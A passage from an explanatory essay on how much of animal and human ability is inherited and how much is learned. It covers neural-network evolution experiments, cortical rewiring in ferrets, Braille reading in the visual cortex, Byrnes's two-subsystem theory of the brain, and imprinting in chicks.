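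Compression clearly helped when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger for the cheetah, to roughly imitate an animal gaining weight as it grows. The cheetahs built by the genomic network ran badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. Those that inherited uncompressed weights improved much more slowly, because they had to give up their tumbling and sliding. A foal born with a simple, conventional gait might likewise adapt more easily as it gets heavier.

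On the photographs, the compressed networks started out performing better than an ordinary network, but from there they improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level by training. In this experiment, then, the genome carried knowledge in Patel's sense but did not improve the learning algorithm, which the engineers had fixed in advance.

### Inheriting faster learning

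Midler and Vazquez's own experiments produced almost the opposite result. They created populations of networks and treated each network's initial weights as its genes. Each network learned for a short time, and then the researchers selected the best performers. The offspring inherited the weights their parent had *before* it learned, with small random changes. Unlike the genomic bottleneck method, this method is not Lamarckian, because nothing a parent learned could pass directly to its offspring.

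One task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary training and ordinary artificial evolution, which selects networks without letting them learn, both produced networks that did this perfectly. A network evolved for 2,000 generations with Midler and Vazquez's procedure kept the pole up for only about five steps, no longer than an untrained network, but it chose the same direction to push as the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

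The other task was to learn facts, such as that a canary can fly. Again, even after 4,000 generations, the evolved networks were no better than untrained ones at the start. But when fully trained, they passed 99% accuracy after 148 rounds, compared with 1,597 for networks without this evolutionary history.

These networks learned from scratch, but something in their initial weights let them learn about eleven times as fast. This fits Patel's idea that evolution prepares an animal to find knowledge. However, he supposes that evolution supplies the learning algorithm, while here the algorithm stayed the same and only the initial weights evolved. An observer who saw an animal that learned this way fail at birth could easily conclude that it had inherited nothing relevant.

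The evidence is still weak. The journal eLife, which published the work with its reviews in August 2026, rated it "incomplete". One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that repeatedly train briefly and receive random changes, but without selection, to show how much selection contributes. Another suggested that evolution had simply pushed apart the network's internal responses to different items, which would make almost any later distinction between them easier to learn. The same reviewer noted that very similar methods already existed. Midler and Vazquez also tested the speed of learning only on the facts, and these were the same facts the networks had evolved on, whereas animals rarely face exactly the problem their ancestors did.

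This kind of preparation also takes a lot of training. The procedure trained 100 networks in each of 4,000 generations for 100 rounds each, a total of 40 million rounds. It saved each later learner about 1,450 rounds, so it would reduce total training only after some 28,000 networks had benefited. A species can easily have that many members, and they would live their lives whether or not doing so prepared later generations.

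The two experiments may have come out so differently because they selected for different things. Shuvaev and colleagues searched for a genome that gives good results before learning, and they got a head start but no faster learning. Midler and Vazquez selected for results after learning and got the opposite, faster learning without a head start. Natural selection can reward both, but a zebra foal has to stand in its first hours to survive long enough to benefit from fast learning.

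### When it pays to inherit a skill

Zador explains the trade-off with two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. Species X is born with 98% of its adult ability, while species Y is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of X's young survive that month, and they can breed sooner, so X replaces Y.

Shuvaev and colleagues turned this into a formula. An animal's chance of surviving each step is 1 − α(1 − c), where c is the share of occasions on which it acts correctly and α measures how dangerous mistakes are. Suppose a step is one day and α is 0.1, so an animal that got everything wrong would have a 10% chance of dying each day. If X acts correctly 98% of the time, its daily risk of death is 0.2%, and 94% of its young survive 30 days. If Y improves steadily from 50% to 100% over those 30 days, just under half of its young survive. With equal numbers of births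 per adult, X would outnumber Y more than a thousandfold after ten generations.

The comparison assumes that learning doesn't make Y a better adult, but often it would, because a genome can't contain what changes from one lifetime to the next. In Zador's example, an animal that lives on fruit might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the trees in its territory are. Similarly, when rat pups first explore an open space outside the nest, cells in a part of the brain called the hippocampus already become active at particular places and form a map. The pups inherit the ability to make maps, but each map depends on the place they explore.

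By this reasoning, walking is a good candidate for inheritance, because gravity doesn't vary and every foal has four legs with the same joints. A mother's appearance is a much worse candidate, because it varies from one foal to the next. Shuvaev and colleagues concede that their model doesn't explain why many mammals, including humans, stay helpless for so long. So we can't conclude from this argument that squirrels or children inherit most of what they can do.

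### Twenty genes, and how learning can lead to inheritance

Learning can help evolution build a skill into the genome, an effect named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this in a simulation with 20 genes. As one of Midler and Vazquez's reviewers explains, some genes in that model leave a connection open, and the animal sets it by learning. Its offspring inherit the open gene rather than the setting the parent learned.

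Suppose that a skill depends on 20 connections, each controlled by one gene and either right or wrong, and that it works only if all 20 are right. Only one of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations works. Without learning, an animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection can't favour any combination over another until an animal gets all 20 right by chance, which has odds of about one in a million.

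Now suppose that genes can also be open, and that an animal can try 1,000 random settings of its open connections during its life, keeping the right combination if it finds it. An animal with ten right genes and ten open ones has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to search, so it has a 62% chance of success. With one more right gene, it has only 512 combinations, and its chance rises to 86%. Every extra right gene now improves the animal's chance, because it halves the number of combinations. An animal with even one wrong gene can't acquire the skill, because learning can't correct that gene.

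Such animals need not be very rare. If each gene starts with a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being open, about three animals in a thousand have no wrong genes. A typical animal in this group has about 13 open genes and an 11% chance of finding the skill. In a population of several thousand, a few animals would find it in the first generation, so selection could begin then.

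Over the generations, wrong genes disappear and right ones replace many of the open ones. The animals then inherit most of a skill that their ancestors had to learn, although no animal passes on what it learned. But the selection pressure to fix more genes weakens as the search gets shorter. With four open genes, an animal needs 16 tries on average, and fixing another gene saves it only eight of its 1,000 tries. If a few extra tries do little harm, evolution may never fix the last few connections.

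For a newborn on open grassland, repeated failed attempts to stand are dangerous. If a bison calf makes about 32 attempts in the minutes before it succeeds, as estimated earlier, blind guessing could settle only about five open connections, since 2⁵ is 32. A real calf surely learns more from a fall than that the attempt failed, so it might settle many more, which would make the skill easier to learn. Real selection is also less strict than in this model, because a calf that stands badly is still better off than one that can't stand at all, and this makes the skill easier to evolve. The model therefore can't predict how much of the ability to stand a calf inherits, but it does explain why a species whose calves had to learn to stand could evolve until they needed very little learning.

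## Whether the cortex runs one algorithm

A genome with too little room to list a brain's connections could save space by repeating one design many times. The cortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, is the best candidate for such a design. It handles sight, hearing, touch, planned movement and, in people, language, yet it looks similar throughout, with most of its cells in six layers. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it looks similar because all of it performs the same basic operation. A patch of cortex that processes sight would then process sound if it received signals from the ears instead of the eyes.

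Cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, is the strongest biological argument for a single learning algorithm. If it is true, evolution has already produced one algorithm that can learn to see, hear and speak.

### How AI researchers used the idea

Jeff Hawkins, who designed handheld computers before turning to neuroscience, built his 2004 book *On Intelligence* around Mountcastle's proposal. He argued that the common operation is to remember sequences and predict what comes next. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, popularised the idea among AI researchers as the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis.

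Jacob Cannell took the idea further in a 2015 essay that describes the brain as a "universal learning machine". In his account, the animal learns every significant mental ability from scratch, but its brain is not a blank slate, because evolution supplies the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argues against uniformity in *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* (2014), but he first sets out the case for it. He mentions work by Ng and Andrew Saxe, who used one algorithm to reproduce facts about both vision and hearing. He also describes a study of the touch cortex in rodents, in which Sean Hill and Henry Markram could account for about 75% of the variation in how cells connected, knowing only which cell types were present. The regularity is impressive, but it comes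 from one area and doesn't show that other areas follow the same wiring rules.

### Sending signals from the eye to the auditory cortex

Better evidence comes from experiments that Mriganka Sur and colleagues began publishing in 1988. They changed which sense sent signals to a ferret's auditory cortex and studied what the cortex did with them.

Signals from the eye normally reach the visual cortex through a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and signals from the ear reach the auditory cortex through a separate relay there. Other fibres from the eye run to the superior colliculus in the midbrain. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery on newborns. Surgeons destroyed the surface layers of the superior colliculus, which removed a target of the fibres from the eye, and cut the fibres that carry signals from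 the ear to the auditory relay. *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus* (Angelucci, Clascá and colleagues, 1997) reports that some fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory relay, where they formed scattered clusters.

The surgeons did not operate on the cortex. Fibres still ran from the auditory relay to the auditory cortex, but they now carried signals from the eye.

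A normal auditory cortex contains a map of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sounds by pitch, so the map has one dimension. Roe, Pallas and colleagues reported in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that the auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets contained a two-dimensional map of the retina.

The cells also became sensitive to the angles of lines. In a normal visual cortex, most cells respond best to lines at one particular angle, and neighbouring cells usually prefer similar angles. At some points all the preferred angles meet, like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to rewired and normal ferrets while recording activity across the cortex. They also injected a tracer at single points to mark the cells elsewhere in the same area that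 send fibres there.

| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average response of cells to visual patterns** | 14.2 spikes a second | 13.7 spikes a second | No visual activity detected |
| **Pinwheel centres per square millimetre** | 4.5 | 1.1 | – |
| **Patches of cells connected to one point** | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| **Size of those patches** | Smallest | Intermediate | Largest |

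Individual cells in the rewired cortex were as selective as normal visual cells for the angle of a line and its direction of movement. The map they formed was cruder, with larger, less regular regions and a quarter as many pinwheels. Since the surgery had changed only the source of the signals, the connections within the cortex must have depended partly on the activity that reached them.

An experiment in hamsters gave a similar result for touch. Métin and Frost (1989), in *Visual responses of neurons in somatosensory cortex of hamsters*, directed fibres from the eye to the relay for touch, and cells in the touch cortex responded to visual stimuli.

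### What the rewired ferrets could see

Even if cells in the auditory cortex respond to light, the animal might experience the light as a noise. Many neuroscientists expected each sensory area to produce its own kind of sensation however it was activated, just as pressing on a closed eye makes us see flashes. Laurie von Melchner and Sarah Pallas, working with Sur, tested this, according to Georgia State University.

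The experimenters rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that they trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared to the normal side of the brain, and right when they heard a sound. The experimenters then showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left.

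Further experiments showed that the rewired auditory cortex was guiding the ferrets' responses to light. When the experimenters destroyed the usual visual relay on the rewired side, the ferrets' detection of light hardly changed. When the experimenters also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to light on that side but still responded to sound.

The ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though they couldn't make out stripes as fine as those a normal visual pathway can resolve. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* endorses the argument that such degraded vision is not the same ability as normal vision. But poor input could have degraded the ferrets' vision. In *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992) note that only a specific population of the retina's output cells grew into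 the auditory relay. Even if auditory cortex ran exactly the same algorithm as visual cortex, it would probably produce poor vision from such input, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the defect is due to the cortex.

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) object that the ferrets only had to detect a light, so nobody has shown that the new sensitivity to angles is of any use to them. The stripe test went beyond detection, but the stripes differed in width rather than angle, so the objection still holds for angles. In 1988, Sur and colleagues suggested only that the primary sensory areas, the first to receive each sense, perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Their conclusion supports one algorithm for sight, hearing and touch, but leaves open whether it extends to planning or language.

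### Braille in the visual cortex

Without any surgery, the visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille. To test whether this activity helps them read, researchers have used magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the cortex beneath them. In an experiment that Makin and Krakauer discuss, blind people made twice as many errors reading Braille when the pulses were delivered over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, as when the pulses missed the head.

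Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex had taken over touch. The pulses disrupted Braille reading more when applied over the visual cortex than over the touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping. In a later experiment, similar pulses disrupted blind people's understanding of words, so the pulses may have impaired Braille reading by disrupting language rather than touch. The effects of the pulses also spread to other parts of the brain.

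*Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* reports a better-controlled experiment on sighted adults. After five days in blindfolds, the adults made fewer errors in telling Braille characters apart, and pulses over the visual cortex disrupted this ability. The pulses had no such effect before the blindfolding, after the blindfolds came off, or in a comparison group that wore none.

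Five days is very little time to grow new long-distance connections. The researchers think the blindfold probably unmasked touch signals that already reached the visual cortex. If so, the experiment shows that visual cortex can use touch, but it is weaker evidence that a patch of cortex can learn to process whatever input it gets.

### Whether a region can change its job

A visual area that responds to touch may still be performing its original function. According to *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, lesions of the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, impair blind people's Braille reading. This part of the cortex includes an area that responds to printed words in sighted readers, and Makin and Krakauer note that the same area becomes active when sighted people learn to read Braille by touch. The area seems to specialise in reading, regardless of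 which sense the reader uses.

Deaf cats show the same pattern. They see better than hearing cats in only two respects, locating objects at the far edge of vision and detecting motion. When researchers cooled the part of the auditory cortex that normally locates sounds, temporarily switching it off, the cats lost their advantage in locating objects. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on their vision. In another experiment, cooling a visual area almost abolished the ability to locate visual targets on one side in both deaf and hearing cats, so the auditory cortex could not replace that area.

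Makin and Krakauer conclude from cases like these that cortex never truly reorganises. They would count a region as reorganised only if it received a new kind of input, performed a computation it could not perform before, and used the result to guide behaviour. They also point to children who had cataracts removed as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately and even experienced some normal visual illusions, which would be surprising if other senses had taken over their visual cortex. But dense cataracts may let some light through, so the children's visual cortex may have had some visual experience before surgery.

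The findings hardest for them to explain concern language. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the visual cortex of people born blind responds more strongly to meaningful words and to sentences with more complex grammar. People with stronger responses also tend to do better on grammar tests. In other experiments, the visual cortex responds to the difficulty of spoken arithmetic. Processing grammar and arithmetic is very different from anything the visual cortex does in sighted people. Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's criteria as a reasonable strict standard and agree that nobody has conclusively shown an entirely new computation. But they don't think stronger versions of existing signals can explain why the responses track task difficulty.

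Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, looked for the origin of this difference in 475 infants about two weeks old. They measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together at rest, and compared the infants with 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. In sighted adults, activity in the visual areas beyond the primary one is more strongly correlated with activity in hearing, touch and movement areas than with activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is active in planning and reasoning. In blind adults the reverse is true, and the infants resembled them. In the primary visual cortex, the infants' correlations fell between those of the two adult groups.

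So a blind child's visual areas probably don't need a new route to the prefrontal cortex, because activity in the two is correlated from the start, and sight normally weakens that correlation. However, a third region that drives both could also produce the correlation. The infants also didn't yet have the adults' pattern, in which language areas at the back of the brain are matched with language areas at the front. Experience apparently produces that matching. These findings are what we would expect if similar tissue could learn different jobs, but its inherited connections made some jobs much more likely than others.

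### Fixed places and different tissue

The same cortical areas appear in nearly the same places in everyone. This is some evidence against a single algorithm, because if any patch of cortex could do any job, we might expect the jobs to end up in different places in different people. But the evidence is weakened because the genome also controls where the fibres from the eyes and ears arrive, so one algorithm with the same inputs in the same places would produce the same map.

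Recovery from brain damage is a more direct test, since healthy cortex might take over the work of damaged cortex. Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities. Some children do recover normal language after a stroke in the left half of the brain, with their language activity in the mirror-image areas on the right. Those areas are also active during language in healthy people. So cortex isn't freely interchangeable, even in a newborn. But a large stroke also destroys the fibres between areas, and cortex can't take over a job if the relevant signals don't reach it.

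The tissue also varies between areas of the cortex. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, asked whether the search for a single cortical circuit was misguided, and they collected evidence of differences in a companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*. The motor cortex lacks a distinct fourth layer, which is where signals from the thalamus mainly arrive in sensory areas. One class of cell makes up about 75% of the inhibitory cells in the primary visual cortex, while a different class is the most common in the prefrontal cortex. The main excitatory cells of the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines (small projections that receive signals) as those of the primary visual areas. They are also more likely to connect back to one another, and some of their synapses get stronger with rapid use, whereas most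 cortical synapses get weaker.

Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex contains different building blocks. Circuits in sensory areas might recognise patterns, those in motor areas might put actions in order, and those in the prefrontal cortex might hold information in mind or bind variables. Binding a variable means attaching a particular item to a general role, as when we understand "dog" as the subject of one sentence and the object of another. Evolution could have produced these blocks by copying an older circuit and modifying the copies. The cells could look alike under a microscope even if chemical labels guided the last stage of their wiring differently in each area. Marcus and colleagues call their list of computations a preliminary guess.

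They also point out that the rewiring experiments involved only primary sensory areas, which may be unusually similar. The fibres from the eye found the auditory relay partly by following chemical cues that the visual and auditory systems share. In 2014, Marcus and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to send visual signals to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex. Makin and Krakauer still treated the outcome of such an experiment as an open question in 2023.

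Marcus and colleagues also argued that uniform artificial networks had made little progress in reasoning and understanding language. Large language models, which use one repeated design, have since made a great deal of progress in both. That removes a reason for thinking that a uniform cortex couldn't support language, though it doesn't show that the cortex is uniform.

### One algorithm with many settings

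Defenders of uniformity can reply that all these differences are settings of one algorithm. A simple model shows how much a setting can do. Suppose a group of cells has activity x, and at each step it keeps a fraction w of that activity through its connections to itself and adds any new input:

xₜ₊₁ = w xₜ + input

If w is 0.5, only 0.1% of the response to a brief signal remains after ten steps, so the group's activity mostly reflects current input. If w is 0.99, about 90% remains, and the group works as a short-term memory. The stronger connections among prefrontal cells could therefore turn a sensory circuit into a memory without a new algorithm.

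The reply also shows that the two sides mean different things by "one algorithm". Marcus and colleagues list computations that adult areas perform, whereas AI researchers usually mean that all areas share a learning rule. The same learning rule can produce one network that recognises faces and another that plays Go, so a long list of different adult computations is compatible with one learning rule. Evidence against a single learning algorithm would have to come from how areas change with experience.

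With enough settings, though, the claim becomes empty, because any two programs can count as one program with a switch. One way to make it meaningful is to count bits, as in the theory of simplicity. Suppose the rule that all areas share takes 100,000 bits to describe, and each of 100 areas needs 20 settings of 5 bits each. The settings add only 10,000 bits, so "one algorithm" is a fair description. If each area instead needed 50,000 bits of its own, those would add 5 million bits, and most of the description would cover the differences between areas. Both totals would fit easily in the human genome, so we can't use its size to decide which is nearer the truth.

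Defenders of the claim would have to name the settings in advance for it to be tested. Experimenters could then apply the same patterns of activity to cells in visual, motor and prefrontal cortex and measure how their synapses change. If one equation with a few different constants predicted all the results, this would be strong evidence for one algorithm. If each area needed an equation with different terms, the cortex would be better described as running many algorithms. Another test would be to send signals from the eye to a newborn animal's prefrontal cortex. If the prefrontal cortex developed a map of the retina and the animal could see with it, a single algorithm would look much more likely. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the fibres might not connect well there.

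### What a uniform cortex would prove

If the whole cortex used one learning rule, that would show that a single rule can serve very different purposes, given suitable settings and inputs. This would support the possibility claim much better than a squirrel that had learned everything it knows, because the human cortex also learns algebra and Braille, which played no part in its evolution.

Finding the same learning rule throughout the cortex wouldn't show that the cortex learns from scratch. Areas with the same rule could still have different, useful connections at birth, either because genes specified them or because retinal waves had already trained them. The cortex could also learn from scratch with a different learning rule in each area.

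The cortex is also only part of the brain. Marcus and colleagues stress that it works closely with the thalamus, with the hippocampus in storing memories, and with the basal ganglia, deeper structures that help select actions. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which supply many reflexes and drives, could be largely hardwired even if every part of the cortex ran the same algorithm.

This makes the fourth premise of the argument from newborn animals doubtful. That premise is that what holds for a foal's first steps holds for the rest of its intelligence, but a foal could inherit its spinal cord's stepping rhythm in full and still have a cortex that has to learn what a pasture looks like.

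## A general learner with innate drives and reflexes

Premise 4 fails if a foal can inherit the ability to walk and still have to learn nearly everything else. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, has developed a detailed theory of how one brain could do both. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch and the rest is useful from birth.

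### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes calls the larger part the learning subsystem. It consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum (a deep structure that helps select actions) and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement). He thinks their signals help the animal no more often than chance at first, and become useful only as it learns. The other part, the steering subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains reflexes and drives shaped by natural selection, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and error signals to learn from.

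| | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| **Main parts** | Cortex, striatum, cerebellum | Hypothalamus, brainstem |
| **Share of the human brain** | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
| **Output before learning** | Useless | Useful |
| **What the genome specifies** | Layout, learning rules and their settings | Particular reactions, drives and training signals |
| **What experience changes** | Billions or trillions of values, usually assumed to be connection strengths | A few quantities, such as how aggressive a mouse is after winning fights |
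| **Where it processes vision** | Visual cortex | Superior colliculus |

Byrnes accepts that animals have many innate behaviours, so this is not a blank-slate theory. He also writes that a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would still learn from scratch, though he believes that one algorithm, with different settings, runs throughout it. He objects that Zador, in his critique of pure learning, treats the brain as a whole and doesn't consider that the cortex and brainstem might differ.

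*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) uses a mouse's fear of birds to explain why a brain would need both parts. A dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird is attacking, and a circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects such shapes and makes the mouse run. The visual cortex couldn't be the detector if it learns from scratch. Different cells may respond to the shape in each mouse, so the genome can't specify which ones to connect to the running circuit. The mouse therefore needs a second visual system with fixed wiring. But a fixed system could not evolve to recognise one particular tree near the nest, so the mouse also needs a cortex that can learn.

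Byrnes expects the steering subsystem to act alone when an animal needs a behaviour at birth or when a single mistake could kill it. A foal's first steps fit this description. The foal's spinal cord and brainstem could get it walking without its cortex. Karpathy could then be right that evolution supplied the connection strengths for running, even if the foal's cortex starts out useless.

### Innate training signals

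Two animals with similar learning algorithms will learn different things if their brains reward different things. Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's rewards high social status. The fostered deer mice that dug like their biological parents might be another example, if they inherited a preference for a certain kind of burrow.

Songbirds provide clearer evidence. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Certain dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to whether each note came out closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and its song stops changing. The bird learns both the song and how to produce it, but its tendency to copy its elders is innate.

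A very simple innate cue can start a long chain of learning. The essay also describes a computer model, published by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in 2012, that starts with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. It labels whatever causes the movement as a hand, and so learns what hands look like. If it also has an innate face detector to help it find eyes, it can then learn to estimate where people are looking, using the assumption that they tend to look towards hands.

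Researchers disagree about how many innate signals a learner needs. Byrnes thinks human babies have separate drives to stand, walk and grasp before they could have learned that these actions are useful. He points out that newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Jacob Cannell, who described the brain as a universal learning machine, replies that this difference comes from the shapes of their arms. In his view, a single general drive to keep as many options open as possible would lead a bat to flap and a baby to flail and eventually walk. The walking robots can't settle the disagreement, because their engineers gave them specific rewards such as forward speed.

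### How a chick learns whom to follow

In filial imprinting, a young precocial animal, such as a chick or gosling, learns to recognise and follow its mother soon after hatching. This involves both an innate preference and a general ability to learn.

Chicks will imprint on objects that look nothing like a hen. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reviews experiments in which chicks watched either a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, lit from inside. The experimenters later let them choose between the two and calculated a preference score, the percentage of their approach that was towards the familiar object, so a score of 50 means no preference. After just 15 minutes of training, chicks still preferred their own object two days later.

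Chicks trained for an hour had about the same average score as those trained for 15 minutes, but their memory was more robust. Seeing the other object the next day weakened the preference for the first one in both groups, but more in the chicks trained for 15 minutes. Chicks also learn finer distinctions with longer experience. After four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model hen, they could tell it from another model with similar plumage.

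The memory seems to reside in the IMM, a region that makes up about 3% of the telencephalon, the large front part of the brain, according to *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting*. The IMM belongs to the pallium, the bird's counterpart of the mammalian cortex, so in Byrnes's theory it is part of the learning subsystem. Chicks whose IMM is removed from both sides of the brain before training don't imprint, but experimenters have found no other effect on their behaviour. In this precocial animal, at least, an early attachment depends on a learning region that the rest of its early behaviour doesn't seem to need.

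This memory may be general, since the IMM can apparently learn a rhythm that never reached it through the eyes. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for five hours in total. When the chicks later saw lights flashing at both rates, they approached the one that matched their stimulation. Stimulating two areas that receive visual signals didn't have this effect.

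Such a flexible learner could easily attach itself to the wrong thing. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* explains that innate preferences direct a chick's attention towards features its mother is likely to have. These include the colour red, which is prominent on a chicken's head, and movement that starts without an outside push.

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested whether chicks recognise the way animals move. They hatched and kept chicks in darkness, then showed them films in which a few points of light marked the body and limbs of a walking animal. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like a living animal, even when that animal was a cat, a potential predator. So chicks seem to inherit an attraction to animal-like movement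 in general rather than a detailed picture of their mother's walk. In a normal nest, the animal they see is usually a hen.

Other experiments have found more specific preferences. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that two-day-old chicks preferred pictures of human faces to scrambled pictures with the same colours, though they had never seen a face, whether another chick's or the experimenter's. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed chicks pairs of hens made of moving points. Female chicks preferred hens that faced each other to hens that stood back to back, but males had no preference. Zanon and colleagues attribute the difference to the males' weaker social motivation, a plausible explanation that the experiment doesn't test.

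By a rough count, the innate part may need to specify only a few bits. Suppose a chick can see 16 things, one of which is its mother. Four bits are enough to pick her out, because 2⁴ is 16. Remembering what she looks like from every side and in different light takes far more. A chick whose genome supplies a crude detector and a good memory can therefore become attached to a particular individual, even though no gene could encode that individual's appearance.

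In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes sketches how this might work in a gosling:

1. The optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, detects something roughly like a mother.
2. It sends a training signal to a circuit in the learning subsystem, which adjusts its connections so that it will respond to the same sight again.
3. About 16 hours after hatching, the training signal stops and the circuit keeps what it has learned.
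4. From then on, the steering subsystem rewards the gosling for being near whatever activates the circuit.

Byrnes says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether his sketch is correct, and the sketch doesn't fit chicks very well. McCabe describes a sensitive period lasting days rather than hours, and seeing a second object the next day can still weaken the first preference. Chicks also go through a stage when they prefer objects slightly different from the familiar one, which may help them learn their mother's appearance from several angles. A circuit that just fixed on one sight would not produce this stage. The division between an innate detector and a learned memory has much better support than Byrnes's account of how they interact.

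### Newborn babies and faces

Mark Johnson, who worked on imprinting with Gabriel Horn, and John Morton developed a similar account for human babies. In their account, an innate mechanism called CONSPEC directs babies' attention to faces, and the baby's brain can then learn from the faces it sees, much as the chick learns from the hen.

*Origins of Knowledge* describes experiments by Goren and colleagues, and later by Johnson and colleagues, in which babies a few hours old followed a moving face-like pattern further than a scrambled or upside-down one. The pattern can be as simple as two spots for eyes above one for a mouth. Johnson and Horn found a similar preference in chicks that had never seen a face.

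It is less clear that babies respond to faces as such. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* reports that newborns look longer at geometric patterns with more elements in the upper half than at the same patterns upside down. Faces are also top-heavy, so a general preference for such patterns could explain some of the results. *Origins of Knowledge* reports that babies followed faces better than top-heavy patterns, which suggests a more specific preference, but the origin of the preference remains in dispute. Either preference would work as a training signal, since most of the top-heavy things near a newborn's eyes are faces.

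Babies have also usually seen faces for several hours before anyone tests them. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, turned to chicks because an experimenter can make sure that a chick has never seen a face. *Face processing in animal models* describes closer relatives of ours, Japanese macaques that were raised for several months without seeing a face. They still preferred faces, and were equally willing to look at those of monkeys and humans. If they then saw only one kind, they came to prefer it. We would expect this from Johnson and Morton's account, in which a crude preference is present before any experience of faces and becomes more precise afterwards.

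### Which parts of the brain act at birth

Byrnes's theory predicts that any useful behavior a newborn or other animal hasn't learned must come from the steering subsystem or the spinal cord. Byrnes cites a 1982 experiment in which Carter, Witt, Kolb and Whishaw removed the cortex of infant rats. The pups still seemed to suckle normally and grew into healthy adults.

So suckling doesn't require a cortex. But the pups kept their striatum and cerebellum, which Byrnes also counts as parts of the learning subsystem, so he calls the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The cortex may also normally do more than this result suggests, because one part of the brain can sometimes compensate for the loss of another.

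The brainstem would have to do more in newborn opossums. They are born after only 11 to 13 days of gestation, climb into their mother's pouch and attach to one of 13 teats. A critic told Byrnes that finding a route around obstacles seemed too complicated for a fixed circuit. Byrnes replied that a pup could manage by moving towards a stronger smell and turning at random when something blocks its way. Such a rule would be simple enough to inherit, but the reply shows only that a fixed circuit could guide the pup.

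On human babies, Byrnes quotes a 2023 paper by the neuroscientist Mark Blumberg and the psychologist Karen Adolph, which argues that "cortical control of eye, face, head, and limb movements is absent at birth" and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. They also say researchers have repeatedly credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. Morton and Johnson reached a similar view in 1991. The cortex could still be learning from what the baby sees and feels before it controls movement.

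Newborns may lack some of the skills attributed to them. Babies stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so when they do it after an adult does, which many books report as copying, it may be a general response to anything interesting. If so, the behaviour doesn't support the view, which Sutton rejects, that imitation is innate.

Two findings in chicks may conflict with Byrnes's theory. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links the innate preference for certain kinds of movement to activity in the lateral septum. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* reports that part of the amygdala responds to a social stimulus in chicks with no visual experience. Byrnes places the lateral septum and part of the amygdala in the learning subsystem. However, these areas may receive signals from a detector elsewhere, such as the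 optic tectum. Experimenters could test this by disabling each area before a chick first sees anything. If the preference disappeared, Byrnes would have to move that area to the steering subsystem or accept that part of the learning subsystem starts out useful.

### Where the brain has the most kinds of cells

A brain region with hundreds of different innate functions might need many specialised cell types, while a region that applies one learning procedure to everything could repeat the same few. Mouse brain atlases published in *Nature* in 2023 provide some support for this. They classify cells by which genes are active and show thousands of types, with the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus and other deep structures rather than the cortex.

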